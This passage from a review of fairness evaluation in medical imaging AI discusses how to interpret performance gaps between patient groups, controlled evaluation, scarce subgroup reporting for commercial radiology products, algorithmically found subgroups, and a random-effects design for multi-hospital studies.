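In MEDFAIR, changing the rule for choosing among trained models could widen or narrow a gap. For Alzheimer's disease, the AUC gap by age fell from 0.047 to 0.010 when Zong and colleagues chose the model with the best worst-group AUC instead of the one with the best overall performance. For macular degeneration, the same switch raised the gap from 0.007 to 0.073, but there were fewer than 80 test scans, so chance could easily explain that increase.

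Finally, a test can treat either patients or images as independent. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race labels among the patients, then tested for a gap in false positive rate. A test that treated images as independent still found a gap 52% of the time, compared with 5% for their own test, which resamples patients.

### When equal performance is a poor sign of fairness

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a perfectly measured gap can be hard to interpret. If the data accurately represent a population with real health disparities, they say, the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups.

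Suppose chest X-rays come in three kinds, and each kind carries the same risk of disease in groups A and B. Group B has more X-rays with faint shadows, perhaps because more of its members work in dusty jobs.

| X-ray | Risk of disease | Group A, per 1,000 | Group B, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 800 | 500 |
| Faint shadow | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| Large shadow | 90% | 100 | 100 |

The model scores each patient with their true risk. At a threshold of 50%, it classifies only large shadows as positive, and its sensitivity is 71% in A (90 of 126 ill patients) but only 50% in B (90 of 180). At a threshold of 10%, it also classifies the faint shadows as positive, and the gap reverses, with a sensitivity of 87% in A and 94% in B.

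The AUC also differs, at 0.92 in A and 0.87 in B, because B has more patients whose X-rays leave the diagnosis uncertain. No model could rank these patients better from the same X-rays, so the advice to fix a ranking gap with a better model does not apply here. Only a better image or an additional test would help. Closing the gap in sensitivity would again mean treating patients with the same risk differently.

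Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation to check for such cases. The auditor reweights the whole patient population so that its mix of X-rays matches group B's, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population and on B. In the example, sensitivity is 50% in both, so the mix of X-rays explains the gap. Auditors can also control for the diagnosis or for the model's score. Controlling for the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group.

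The method has limits, some of which Pfohl and colleagues point out. A model that overlooked large shadows would miss most of the ill patients in both groups and still pass the check, because it would treat identical X-rays identically. Controlling for the whole image is also uninformative when the patient's group can be identified from the image, as race largely can from chest X-rays. The patients whose images resemble those of group B are then the patients in B, so the auditor compares the group with itself. Controlling for a few characteristics, such as age and X-ray view, avoids this problem but may leave out others that matter. Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated and census data, not on medical images.

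Selection bias is harder to deal with. In one of their simulations, the dataset includes 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but only 50% of the ill people in group A and 25% in group B. If 20% of each group is really ill, prevalence in the dataset is 13.5% for A and 7.2% for B. A model that fits these data and can tell the groups apart would give a patient with a true risk of 50% a score of 0.38 in A and 0.24 in B. On test patients from the same records, both scores would look correct. An auditor would probably attribute the extra missed cases in B to its lower prevalence and consider the model sound. Controlled evaluation can't reveal the error either, unless the auditor knows how patients entered the dataset.

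### Why subgroup results are still needed

Pfohl and colleagues still want auditors to report performance by subgroup, supplemented by controlled evaluation. An overall result can hide a complete failure in one group. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe a system that is right for all 90 people in one group and wrong for all ten in another, giving an overall accuracy of 90%. DeepDerm's low sensitivity for cancers on dark skin may come partly from rare diseases, but researchers had to compare skin types before they could investigate the cause.

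Such results are scarce for commercial products. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Of the 366 eligible studies that recorded patients' sex, 59 gave performance by sex. Only 45 studies gave the racial or ethnic mix of their patients, and eight of those gave results for each group. Neither newer studies nor studies without the manufacturer's funding were significantly more likely to include subgroup results.

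Walston and colleagues also calculated how poor a hidden subgroup result could be. If a subgroup makes up a share $x$ of the diseased patients and overall sensitivity is $S$, the worst case is that every missed patient belongs to that subgroup:

$$S_{\min} = 1-\frac{1-S}{x}$$

For one chest X-ray product, the average sensitivity was 84% and women made up 47% of patients, so sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. For a group making up 14% of patients, it could have been zero. Nothing suggests that such extremes occur, but they would be consistent with the overall figure.

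Publishing the missing results would not always be enough to compare patient groups reliably. Walston and colleagues estimate that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires at least 139 diseased patients of each sex, and that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small for a comparison by sex. Even with 139 patients in each group, the difference between the sexes would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

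### Subgroups found by an algorithm

The largest performance gaps may not be between demographic groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the October 2026 study of a model that detects an enlarged heart, used an algorithm to sort X-rays into groups by their visual features and the model's scores. The researchers used validation images to define 15 groups, then measured performance on separate test images.

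| | Groups by sex, age or race | Groups found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.43 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUC | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The algorithm partly creates these gaps, because it uses the model's scores to form the groups. One group consists almost entirely of images that the model classified as positive, so its sensitivity and false positive rate are both inevitably near 1. Selecting patients by score also lowers the AUC. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the AUC falls from 0.86 to about 0.72 when only patients who score above the threshold are included. In the study, the group classified as positive had the lowest AUC, 0.67, and the only one that differed significantly from the rest. Grouping images by their visual features alone would be a fairer test.

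The method can still uncover problems that a demographic comparison would miss. When the researchers added two artificial marks to X-rays, the algorithm separated all four combinations without being told about them. Among the real images, it found a poorly performing group in which many patients had pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on this group raised its balanced accuracy on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%, but with only 200 such images, the improvement could be due to chance. The groups the algorithm found were more closely related to the type of X-ray than to demographics. The study used an extended version of CheXpert, so it adds no evidence from a new hospital.

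### What one benchmark can show

Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis set beforehand and account for other factors that affect performance. They consider most well-known subgroup evaluations exploratory.

In MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues argue that a general claim about a method requires significance tests across several datasets. They test their methods this way, but not the gaps between patient groups. They also chose datasets with possible sources of bias, such as noisy labels and unequal group sizes, which makes sense for a benchmark of methods meant to reduce bias. Gaps in most of these datasets would therefore not show that most medical imaging tasks have them. A benchmark like this can establish that a gap exists in a particular dataset and compare methods under the same conditions.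 It can't estimate how common gaps are, because its datasets are not a sample from a defined set of tasks and hospitals.

### A study that could support a general claim

A study designed to make that estimate would need these steps:

1. List the diagnostic tasks and hospitals the claim is meant to cover, and draw a random sample. The hospitals should come from several countries, record the relevant attributes and have no images in the encoders' pretraining data.
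2. Fix the subgroups, training procedure, model selection rule, performance measures and threshold rule before seeing any results.
3. Set the limit for the equivalence tests, for instance 0.05 in AUC. For error rates, doctors and patients could set the limit by considering how many additional missed cases they would accept.
4. Obtain independent diagnoses for a random part of the data, including the part used to set thresholds. The mammogram experiment by Stanley and colleagues shows how much damage a threshold based on wrong labels can do.
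5. Test by patient and report each hospital separately. A confidence interval entirely beyond the limit shows an important gap, and one entirely within it shows equivalence.
6. Treat all other comparisons as unresolved, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends for small subgroups. In a simulation there, a true gap of 0.15 was detectable in about 9% of runs with five people in the subgroup and 95% with 120.

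The last step is to combine the hospitals in a random-effects model, which allows the true gap to vary between them. For one task and two named groups, such as women and men, let $d_i$ be the measured difference at hospital $i$:

$$d_i = \mu + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\tau^2), \qquad e_i \sim N(0,s_i^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average true difference, $\tau$ describes how much the true difference varies between hospitals, and $s_i$ is the standard error at hospital $i$. Because the difference can be positive or negative, noise in it cancels out on average, whereas noise always adds to the gap between the best and worst groups. Tasks tested on the same patients would need an extra term for the hospital they share.

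With this model, "widespread" can be defined precisely as the share of hospitals where the true difference exceeds the limit. If the average difference is 0.02 and $\tau$ is 0.04, about 27% of hospitals have a true difference of more than 0.05 in one direction or the other, although the average alone would suggest that the problem is negligible.

It also shows that adding hospitals can be more useful than adding patients at each one. With 20 hospitals and about 150 diseased patients per group at each, $s_i$ for AUC is roughly 0.03, and the 95% interval for the average difference extends 0.022 on either side. Most individual hospitals' results would still be inconclusive at that size. Doubling the number of hospitals would narrow the interval for the average to 0.015 on either side, while even an unlimited number of patients at the same 20 hospitals would narrow it only to 0.018.
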